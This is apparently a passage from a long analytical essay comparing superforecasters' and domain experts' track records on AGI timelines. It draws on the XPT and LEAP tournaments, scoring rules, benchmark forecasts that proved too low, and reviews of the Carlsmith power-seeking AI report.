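Many past long-range forecasts were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would come into use between 1972 and 1988 included no standard for reliability. Another from the same year was that automation would reach "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a computer that beat people at chess but could do nothing else would count. Other forecasts were precise enough to score, such as one from 1972 that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

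Even the precise forecasts rarely came with probabilities, so their calibration is hard to check. Muehlhauser also found few records of what a simple rule or an ordinary well-read person would have predicted at the time, so it is hard to tell whether accurate forecasts showed insight or the questions were easy. Most forecasters had little reason to try hard, because nobody had planned to check their forecasts.

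The AGI forecasts from the XPT and LEAP avoid most of these faults. They have probabilities, dates and some way of deciding the answer, and several groups answered the same questions. That will make them very useful for judging forecasters in 2050, but they offer little help in deciding whom to trust now.

Some writers have tried to grade the old predictions anyway. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* quotes a review of futurists by Dan Luu, who found that the more accurate ones knew their subjects deeply and had learned from past mistakes. Those who applied one big idea to everything, such as Moore's law or environmental collapse, did badly. Their poor record matches Tetlock's contrast between hedgehogs and foxes. The link between deep knowledge and accuracy is closer to the nuclear result than to Tetlock's finding that specialists had little advantage.

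Long-range forecasting is easier with long, steady series of data. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* found that simple statistical models were reasonably well calibrated when forecasting economic variables 10 and 25 years ahead. A century of economic growth gives such models a lot of data. AGI has never happened, so a forecaster can only extend trends in something else, such as computing power or test scores, and then judge what level would amount to AGI.

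### Forecasters and experts over two to ten years

A few comparisons cover periods of several years, longer than the tournaments but shorter than the 25-year study. The economist Matt Clancy cites two of them in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) as reasons to trust superforecasters over experts on engineered pandemics.

One study is by David Rhys Bernard, who asked academics, experienced forecasters and members of the public to predict the effects of development programmes two to nine years after they began. Clancy calls the forecasters superforecasters, but Bernard's funding appeal, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, used the word loosely for people with excellent records on any of three public forecasting sites. He recruited fewer than 30, partly because many wanted more than the $50 an hour he offered.

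Bernard summarised the results on Manifund, where he had raised the money. Everyone had given a range of likely effects as well as a best guess. Forecasters did better than academics when Bernard scored the whole range, but their best guesses were no more accurate. All the groups were overconfident, though forecasters were less so.

If this carries over to AGI, superforecasters' main advantage is knowing how unsure to be, and an outsider should pay more attention to their ranges than to their medians. For the "advanced AI" question in the XPT, the range was 2035 to 2120, and the much-quoted median was 2060. Even that range may be too narrow, since Bernard's forecasters were overconfident about programmes that lasted less than a decade.

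*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) compared forecasts of results from 100 research projects. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field made no difference, and the more confident forecasters were less accurate. Some people, whom DellaVigna and Vivalt also call "superforecasters", did well across many studies. This supports the idea of a general forecasting skill, but predicting what an experiment will find is quite unlike predicting when someone will invent something.

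Clancy's other comparison concerns biological weapons and includes no superforecasters. For a 2014 report, Gary Ackerman and colleagues asked futurists and biosecurity experts how likely various groups were to carry out a biological attack between 2013 and 2022. Clancy added up the probabilities and got 1.23 expected attacks from the experts' low estimates, 2.75 from their middle estimates and 5.4 from their high ones. Apparently there was one attack. Clancy counts this mildly in the superforecasters' favour because, in the XPT, the typical superforecaster rated the danger from engineered pandemics about as low as the least worried fifth of experts did.

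The attack count is very mild evidence about the accuracy of the estimates. If attacks happen independently and the true expected number was 2.75, there would be one attack or none about 24% of the time. Only the high estimates look clearly wrong, since with 5.4 expected attacks there would be that few only about 3% of the time. Clancy also considers this weak evidence.

### Habits that work for months

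More worryingly, success on short questions may teach forecasters the wrong lessons for long ones. Sempere, who belongs to the forecasting group Samotsvety, suggests that tournament forecasters learn to expect slower change than other people do. This is often right on questions that close within months, since most governments survive that long and most negotiations drag on. But small changes add up over decades, and the same instinct could make forecasters much too cautious about predicting change. They may not be able to correct for it, because they can see that an intuition works without knowing where it came from. Sempere adds that they have worked during a period of fairly slow technological change and may have adapted to it.

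The 1988 and 1997 forecasts offer mixed support. Participants slightly underestimated how many borders would change at every horizon, as Sempere would expect, but over 25 years they overestimated how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Sempere doesn't regard long-range forecasting as hopeless. He cites the experts' 25-year Brier score of 0.07 on one set of questions as respectable, but that was the score for all participants on the nuclear questions, and the specialists did better, with 0.05.

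The evidence is clearer that people don't adjust enough for the length of a forecast. If the chance of an event is *f* in each period and the periods are independent, its chance over *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. Someone who gives 20% for the next five years should give 36% for ten years and 67% for 25, unless they expect the risk to change. Most participants who started at 10% or more gave lower long-range figures than this formula implies. The nuclear specialists came closest to it. Superforecasters may be better at this than the participants were, but their inconsistent growth forecasts for 2070 and 2100 suggest that they can make similar mistakes.

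Sempere's other example concerns rare events. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a severe pandemic each year. One forecaster correctly says 2% every year, and another says 0%. In every year without a pandemic, the first scores 0.0004 and the second scores a perfect 0. The first scores better only in a year with a pandemic, with 0.96 against 1. There is a 67% chance of no pandemic in twenty years, so the worse forecaster will probably have the better record over that period.

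One of Clancy's arguments for superforecasters is based on XPT participants' forecasts of disasters unrelated to AI, such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes. The third of participants most worried about AI put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.14%, and the least worried third put it at 0.01%. Clancy infers that either the experts are too pessimistic in general or the superforecasters are too optimistic. He thinks it more likely that the experts are too pessimistic, because pessimists might well choose to study catastrophes, while he sees no reason why overly optimistic people should do well in tournaments. Sempere's example supplies a reason, because overly optimistic forecasters do better for as long as the catastrophe doesn't happen.

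The effect is probably small, though. An advantage of 0.0004 on an occasional question would hardly change anyone's ranking in the IARPA tournament, where most questions had much less lopsided answers. The tournament is unlikely to have selected people for ignoring rare events, but it did little to test how well forecasters judge such events.

In a real example from 1997, nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 5% to the use of a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and generalists gave 13%. No country used one, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in those ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 over the 10- and 25-year questions, compared with 0.73 for the generalists. Tetlock and colleagues suggest using a logarithmic score for such questions, which penalises forecasters far more heavily for giving a tiny probability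 to something that happens. That would discourage them from dismissing catastrophes, but the ranking would still depend on whether one event took place.

### Why a one-year record can't settle a 20-year question

A long record of short forecasts would still leave a problem even if the forecasters had no bad habits. Suppose that the chance of AGI is 3% each year, given that it hasn't arrived yet. One forecaster says 3% and another says 5%. When the true probability is *p*, the expected Brier score for a forecast of *f* is:

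*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first part is the same for everyone, and the second is the penalty for being wrong about the probability. On a question about the next year, the forecasters' expected scores are:

- 3% forecaster: 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291
- 5% forecaster: 0.0291 + 0.02² = 0.0295

The difference is 0.0004, but the two forecasts imply very different dates. If AGI has a constant chance *f* of arriving each year, the chance that it has arrived reaches 50% after log 0.5 / log(1 − *f*) years. This median wait is about 23 years at 3% a year and about 13.5 years at 5%. That difference would matter a great deal to someone planning a career or a research programme.

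Luck easily outweighs a difference of 0.0004. The better forecaster would need to answer nearly 1,200 independent questions of this kind to come out ahead about 98% of the time, which is the chance when their expected lead is twice its standard error. That is more than twice as many questions as IARPA asked on all subjects. The logarithmic score would require slightly more.

A question about the next 25 years would separate the two much more clearly. They would give 53% and 72%, and the expected difference between their scores would be about 0.036, 90 times as large. But the question could take up to 25 years to resolve.

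In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance of AGI by 2050, and AI specialists gave 46%. Spread evenly over 28 years, these are yearly chances of about 0.8% and 2.2%, and the expected difference in Brier score on a one-year question is about 0.0002. This is a rough guide, because neither group really expected the chance to be the same every year. Still, two forecasters could be equally good at anything a short tournament can measure and disagree this much about 2050.

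### Scoring forecasts before the answer is known

Forecasts about 2050 can't be scored for decades, so researchers have looked for ways to reward or check long-range forecasts earlier. Promising to pay the winners later works badly for AGI. Sempere points out that if AI makes everyone very rich, a prize for having predicted it will be worth little, so a forecaster who cares about the prize should bet against that outcome.

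Besides giving their own probabilities, participants in the XPT predicted what other superforecasters and the experts would say. The organisers could score these predictions as soon as the tournament ended, and hoped that people would have to understand the opposing arguments to do well.

Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts also tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters, the fifth who were best at this put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the fifth who were worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy takes this as a reason to believe the lower estimates, since the people who gave them seem to have understood the other side better.

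Forecasters who gave low probabilities may have predicted others' views better simply because people tend to assume that others think as they do. If most of a group gives about 1%, someone who also believes 1% can predict the group well without understanding anybody's arguments, while someone who believes 30% has to make an effort to imagine the typical view. The low forecasters could therefore do better without any special insight. The method also rewards accurate predictions of what experts will say, even if the whole group is wrong about AGI.

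Another approach is to chain forecasts together by asking forecasters to predict what a trusted group will say in a year about the chance of AGI by 2050. This question resolves quickly and rewards forecasters for anticipating new evidence. But it gives them no reason to correct a mistake they expect the group to keep making. Sempere also notes that each link in the chain adds work and takes the question further from what people want to know.

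Tetlock's own proposal uses real events. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, a conversation with Nathan Labenz, he describes asking experts for short-range milestones that would be more likely if the world were heading toward a distant outcome. For widespread autonomous robot warfare by 2025, one milestone was a walking robot completing an army navigation course by 2020. The experts thought this milestone was 2.5 times as likely if such warfare was coming as if it was not.

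Suppose someone gives the distant outcome a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If the robot completes the course, the odds become 2.5 to 4, or a 38% chance. Forecasters can also build a track record on the milestones before the distant outcome is known. People who expect AGI at different times can say in advance which events should change their minds, which makes their long-range disagreements more concrete.

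The likelihood ratios are still guesses. If the right ratio for the robot was 1.2, the probability should have risen only to 23%, and scoring forecasts of the milestone would not reveal the mistake. Tetlock doesn't claim that the experts' list is correct. The experts also have to think of the right milestones. Those he mentions for an AI-driven industrial revolution include victory at the board game Go, driverless taxis and the automation of accounting jobs, but none involves language models, even though AI went on to advance through them.

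## How superforecasters did on AI questions that have resolved

As of December 2026, none of the AGI questions that superforecasters answered in the XPT or LEAP has resolved. The next XPT questions, including the ones about Bostrom and "advanced AI", resolve in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The closest test is how superforecasters did on components of AGI, such as solving mathematics problems and completing long software tasks, and on its early effects, such as AI companies' revenue.

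The answers to such questions can remove a reason to expect AGI late without showing that it will arrive soon. An AI that could do most intellectual work would have to be good at mathematics, so someone who expected AI to stay bad at mathematics for decades had a reason to expect AGI late. If AI becomes good at mathematics sooner, that reason is gone, but others may remain, because an AI can be excellent at mathematics and still unable to run an office.

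### AI in the XPT

FRI ran the XPT from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants forecast alone, then with others from their own group (superforecasters or experts), then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, FRI designed the process to reward both accurate forecasts and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

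In that series, the Forecasting Research Institute reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its September 2025 announcement of the first accuracy results reverses those numbers. The difference is too small to matter to the results.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of them concerned well-known tests of AI, and these are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

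| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
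| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An unbiased forecaster would have overestimated AI on some questions and underestimated it on others. Over many such questions, the probability they gave to AI doing at least as well as it did would average about 50%. Both groups' averages were far below that, and the superforecasters' average was much lower than the other group's.

How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four results were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening and the experts' about 1 in 500, which would favour the experts' view of AI by roughly 65 to 1. But large language models produced all four results, so anyone who misjudged how fast these models would improve was likely to miss on all of them. On a typical single question, the experts' probability was about three times the superforecasters',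 and the strength of the evidence is probably closer to 3 to 1 than to 65 to 1. In addition, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes the experts who forecast AI progress in 2022 as a small sample.

The journalist Kelsey Piper and a co-author wrote that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people. A comment under *The case for AGI by 2030* says the superforecasters' forecasts of computing power were also very wrong, and calls their view of AGI "ultimately pretty weak evidence".

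### Too much progress in climate technology

On the XPT's climate questions, by contrast, both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million.

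Superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did on both AI and climate. This made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate, so they don't underestimate every new technology. Their lower expectations fit Sempere's suggestion that tournament forecasters learn to expect slow change. If that caused the AI misses, superforecasters were applying a general caution that works for most technologies but failed for AI, rather than misreading the evidence about AI in particular.

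Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Only about 3% of participants would score lower than that.

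On average, individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. FRI attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done badly on questions about AI test scores, since it would have predicted the 2022 scores, but there were too few of these questions to hurt its average much.

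The group median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants. Weak evidence suggests that it beat a rule that predicts no change, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The published AGI figures are also medians, so the group median is the fairest comparison, although AGI has no trend to extrapolate.

Accuracy on these 38 questions had a near-zero correlation with estimates of long-run risk, but the two could still be related. A few dozen questions, many of them easy, measure a person's skill only roughly, and this noise pushes any correlation towards zero. FRI hopes the questions resolving in 2030 will show whether accuracy over five to eight years is more informative.

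### AI outran the LEAP forecasts within a year

LEAP's participants had seen ChatGPT and its successors before they made their first forecasts in the summer of 2025. By then superforecasters and experts mostly agreed. In the first three waves, their forecasts of AI progress were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of cases. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26% and more in 4%.

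FrontierMath consists of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take an expert hours or days to solve. When FRI asked forecasters about it, the best AI score was 19%. The median expert predicted 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030, and FRI reports that superforecasters made similar predictions. In October 2026, Todd compared LEAP forecasts with what had happened and found that AI had scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

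The first of those forecasts was not bad. The median expert also put a 50% chance on a score between about 23% and 41% at the end of 2025, and the outcome was just inside that range. The longer forecasts failed. The median expert gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 93% by the end of 2030, and AI passed that score more than four years early.

Todd forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, by the end of 2026. Todd reports that this was well above the average forecast among experts, superforecasters and the public. AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

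Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it had reached $100 billion by July. Annualised revenue is roughly a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so it could fall before the year ends, but the forecast was clearly too cautious about how quickly the companies would reach $90 billion. Use of AI at work also grew faster than expected. Most panelists thought AI would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

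Todd is not a neutral judge, having published an essay in March 2025 arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and LEAP's misses make that essay look better. But Todd also acknowledges missing on two of the formal forecasts in the article, both of which were much too slow, and the scores and revenue figures don't depend on anyone's opinion about AGI.

### The slowdown that forecasters expected

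Superforecasters had become somewhat bolder by the spring of 2026. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long each task would take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected it to reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year, and the median expert expected 3.4. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In October, Todd thought the record was on track to reach 6 hours by the end of the year.

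The forecast dates for eight-hour tasks are 2028 for superforecasters and 2030 for experts. These forecasts are evidence that superforecasters have changed their minds since 2022, but they don't yet show that the change was correct, because neither date has arrived.

Both groups' answers imply that progress would slow. Going from 1.5 to 3.5 hours and going from 3.5 to 8 hours are both 2.3-fold increases. Superforecasters expected the first to take a little over eight months and the second to take until 2028, which is at least a year. The experts' answers imply an even sharper slowdown, with the first increase taking eight months and the second at least three years.

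The FrontierMath forecasts from 2025 follow the same pattern. The median expert expected a rise of 12 percentage points in roughly half a year, then 24 points over two years, then 20 points over three years. These forecasts levelled off at 75%, well before the slowdown that occurs as scores approach 100%. AI actually gained 54 points in the first nine months of 2026.

These are medians from separate questions, and a forecaster may have good reasons to expect a slowdown. Companies might run short of computing power, or long tasks might be harder to train for. Still, panelists assumed that the recent pace would hold for the next few months and then ease, and on FrontierMath it didn't ease. An AGI date in the 2040s depends almost entirely on the pace in those later years. The assumption of a slowdown therefore matters least in the short-range forecasts that people can check soon.

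Todd made similar mistakes and offers two explanations. First, nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older, slower trend, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the two, but AI stayed on the faster trend. Second, Todd had thought about benchmark gains in percentage points rather than proportional changes. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who saw the first rise and expects another two-point gain from 10% will predict 12% instead of 20%.

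### A Millennium Prize problem

The largest recent surprise was in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and in the next 25 years mathematicians solved one. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports LEAP panelists' estimates of the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of these problems. The survey ran in August and September 2025 and included 58 superforecasters. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and superforecasters gave similar answers.

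*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, top human and AI superforecasters were giving a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as subject experts. AI-assisted work has now produced solutions to several of the prize problems.

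A single miss on a 5% forecast could be bad luck, but the forecasts for MATH, MMLU, the Olympiad and FrontierMath were also too low.

The earlier LEAP forecasts show where the caution may have come from. Many panelists who gave low probabilities cited the base rate of one solution in 25 years. That rate, 4% a year, gives about 9% by the end of 2027, just under 20% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The first two figures almost match the panel's medians of 10% and 20%. Panelists may have reached their answers in other ways, but in effect they expected AI to solve prize problems over the next five years at about the rate at which human mathematicians had solved them without it.

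The base rate was a poor guide here because the people in the reference class worked on the problems with a different tool. Panelists who gave high probabilities mostly ignored the base rate or argued that AI had made it irrelevant. They cited the Olympiad gold medals, FrontierMath, and a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems.

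Some of the forecasts may have been low because the prize rules require at least two years between publication of a solution and an award. Many panelists thought this made success by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, whatever AI could do. In December 2026 the prizes for the new solutions were still unclaimed. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter in another way, since it requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026 its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035. An outsider who reads such forecasts as estimates of what AI can do will overestimate the forecasters' scepticism. However, delays of two or three years can't explain why LEAP panelists gave a 40% chance of no such success by 2040.

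People who knew about AI made this mistake too. In a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind. Todd himself estimated a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Specialists as a group did no better than superforecasters on this question, whatever advantage the AI experts had on the four XPT tests.

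Before the result, an FRI interviewer asked a professional superforecaster whether the Millennium question was harder than most, since a single solved problem gives so little to go on. The superforecaster said that it hadn't felt harder, but that only the eventual accuracy of the forecasts would settle the matter (Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). The forecaster's sense of the question's difficulty therefore gave no warning of the result.

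### Forecasts that were right, or too optimistic

*2025 in AI predictions* lists several predictions that overestimated AI, including one that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI model solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. That forecast earned a Brier score of 0.36, while the 5% forecast for 2026 earned 0.90. Both forecasters were wrong about the year, but the moderately confident one received a much smaller penalty.

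A better-documented case is the forecasting survey that AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews the results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
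| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and too optimistic about SWE-Bench Verified. They did much worse on revenue. Many assumed it would keep doubling or tripling each year, but it grew nearly fivefold. The starting revenue figure was also out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that a current one would have raised their forecasts to about $19 billion at most.

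Few of the 421 respondents were superforecasters. AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. On FrontierMath, their forecasts were closer than those the LEAP experts made about half a year later, with more recent results to go on. But a group that already expects fast progress will score well in a year of fast progress, so one such year can't show that its members are better forecasters.

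The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers of its models. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which it did. Many respondents had doubted that AI could give much help to people without expertise. Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts also drastically underestimated how much AI would help in another study.

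An older Metaculus tournament on AI progress had more balanced errors. Its forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other indicators, and a review for Open Philanthropy found no evidence of bias in either direction across all the questions. Accuracy was not clearly worse on questions about two years ahead than on those under a year, but the forecasts only narrowly beat chance, so accuracy had little room to fall.

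Todd and most forecasters also correctly expected that AI would not have large effects on economic output or employment by now. Superforecasters' caution about how quickly people will adopt AI may yet prove right. In 2025 they expected driverless cars to provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, while experts expected 20%. The professional superforecaster whom FRI interviewed thought the cars would eventually take nearly the whole market, but that companies would have to expand city by city, dealing with one set of rules after another.

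Superforecasters aren't always more cautious than experts about adoption, though. They expected AI-discovered drugs to earn 45% of the sales of recently approved American drugs by 2040, while experts expected 25%.

### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

Alexander calls AI an anomaly, where forecasting methods that work elsewhere seem to fail, and writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. AI forecasting systems have made the same error, so replacing human superforecasters with them would not fix it. Some specialists Alexander consulted disagree that there is a problem. One reason to take their view seriously is that the misses are closely connected. If AI happens to progress unusually fast, careful forecasters will guess too low on nearly every question for several years, and they will look biased even if their method was sound at the time.

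Even a genuine bias on benchmarks doesn't translate directly into an error about AGI. Suppose that in 2025 a forecaster expected AI to nearly master FrontierMath in 2031 and expected AGI in 2047. AI nearly mastered FrontierMath in 2026, five years early. The forecaster could respond in at least three ways:

- Keep 2047, because the benchmark turned out to be easier than it looked and has little to do with most people's jobs.
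- Move to 2042, because AI is five years ahead and the remaining obstacles will take as long as before.
- Move to about 2029, because six years of expected progress took only one. At that pace, the 22 years to AGI would take less than four.

The miss alone doesn't show which of these is right. The answer depends on how closely benchmark scores track the ability to do whole jobs, and experienced AI forecasters disagree about that. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects AGI early, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for a wait of several decades. Much of their disagreement is about what benchmarks measure, and much less of it is about how fast scores will rise.

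In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 predicted the 2025 scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. So an outsider who knew which respondents had predicted the scores best still could not have told from that whose AGI date to believe.

There are good reasons to expect AI to do better on tests than in jobs. RE-Bench tasks come with clear goals and quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks going on at once. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks that models are becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people with early AGI dates, but more useful at the slower rate predicted by people with late dates. The lack of effects on output and employment fits that view. AI companies' revenue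 doesn't, since customers presumably pay for AI because they find it useful, and revenue was about twice what even the AI Digest respondents expected.

Forecasting AI's future may also come to depend more on predicting politics and the economy than on predicting test scores. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who foresaw AI's technical progress did so largely by taking steady trends seriously, and that this method works poorly for politics, where their record is worse. If AGI now depends as much on laws, investment and public opinion as on research, wrong benchmark forecasts are a weaker guide to whose AGI date is most accurate.

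These misses count most against AGI forecasts that relied on the assumptions they disproved. They weaken a superforecaster's 2022 prediction of late AGI much more if it assumed that language models would struggle with mathematics than if it assumed that companies would be slow to trust AI with whole jobs. Superforecasters have also revised their views since 2022, by more than the experts did, so adjusting their 2026 forecasts toward an earlier AGI date because of the XPT results may correct an error that they have already partly corrected. They probably haven't corrected all of it, since they gave the 5% chance of a Millennium Prize solution after their spring revision, only a few months before AI produced one.

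## Whether forecasting skill can stand in for knowledge of AI

AGI has no past cases, so a forecaster has to decide what it resembles before estimating a base rate. Someone who knows little about AI may struggle to make that decision well.

### What AGI resembles

An old rule for events that have never happened, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, shows how much depends on this decision. After *m* years without the event, the rule gives a chance of *n* / (*m* + *n* + 1) that it will happen in the next *n* years. For a forecaster in 2022 who wants the chance of AGI by 2050, *n* is 28, and the answer depends on when the count begins:

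- From the beginnings of AI research, about 75 years earlier: 28 / 104 = 27%
- From 2012, when deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, began to take over the field: 28 / 39 = 72%

The rule is far too crude to use on its own. Still, its first estimate is close to the 20.5% that XPT superforecasters gave, and its second is well above the AI specialists' 46%. Whether to count the decades before 2012 depends on how much deep learning changed the problem, which can't be determined from a base rate.

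More careful methods also produce different estimates. Hadshar quotes an XPT team that listed several estimates collected by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. One method, based on how often ambitious research projects succeed, gave a 13% chance by 2060. Another, which compares the computing needed to train an AI with the computing done by a brain, gave about a 50% chance by 2055.

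Thomas Larsen, an AI researcher who argues against deferring to superforecasters at all, thinks that most of the disagreement about AI risk comes down to whether AI is more like a new technology or a new intelligent species. Technologies usually take decades to change the world, and many have disappointed their early enthusiasts, whereas the arrival of humans was a disaster for large mammals on most continents.

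The species comparison is more useful for thinking about what AI might do than about when it will arrive. Evolution has produced human-level intelligence only once, and one case isn't enough to estimate a rate per decade. The comparison can still affect forecasts of the arrival date indirectly. Someone who expects AI to take over the work of improving AI may expect the last steps to AGI to go quickly, while someone who thinks of AI as an ordinary technology will expect the usual delays.

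*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains why a single probability can be misleading here. Imagine a die with a star on one side and three other sides that may or may not have one. Someone could reasonably answer 1/6 when asked how confident they are of rolling a star, counting only the side they are sure of, and 4/6 when asked how plausible a star is, counting every side that might have one. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from this kind of ignorance, and recommends methods that keep the two figures separate.

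A superforecaster who gives a 20% chance of AGI by a certain date might have good evidence for 20%, or might be unsure whether the right comparison gives 5% or 70%. In the second case, the forecaster should change their mind much more readily when new evidence about AI comes in, but an outsider can't tell from the number which case applies.

### Good Judgment's reviews of the Carlsmith report

The most detailed record of superforecasters' reasoning about AI comes from a project that Good Judgment ran in 2022 and 2023 under a $231,000 contract with Open Philanthropy. Superforecasters reviewed *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, a report by Joseph Carlsmith, who worked for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith breaks the path to catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability. The first step is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build "APS" systems, which are AI systems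 that are better than the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, can make and carry out plans, and understand their situation well enough to plan around it.

Twenty-one superforecasters reviewed the report individually in September 2022. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. It then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and revise their answers, and other superforecasters joined in. The final updates came in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4.

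In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith (2023) reports that the superforecasters' final median forecasts were a 12% chance of AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. But their median forecast that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 was 80%, higher than Carlsmith's own 65%. Carlsmith notes that the 40% and the 80% are compatible because the definitions differ, but isn't sure this justifies such a large gap. Someone could quote the 80% to present the group as more bullish than an AI analyst, or the 40% to present it as doubtful that AGI will arrive by 2070.

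Other skilled forecasters gave quite different answers. A few months earlier, in the survey that followed the XPT, superforecasters had given only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. In 2022 Samotsvety gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years, nearly three times Good Judgment's 12% for 2043. Both groups included people with some AI expertise, and most members of Samotsvety had read or skimmed the Carlsmith report too, so familiarity with its arguments can't easily explain the gap.

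Recruitment may explain some of the difference, because Samotsvety had found some of its members through social connections in effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. But it doesn't explain all of the difference, because the five members who had not been deeply involved in the movement before joining gave 26%.

The superforecasters in Good Judgment's group who knew about AI didn't agree with each other either. In the first round, the ten AI experts' probabilities for APS systems by 2070 ranged from 9% to 91.5%, with a median of 75%, compared with a range of 5% to 90% and a median of 60% among the non-experts. Someone deferring to a superforecaster who knew about AI could therefore have ended up with almost any view, depending on which one they chose.

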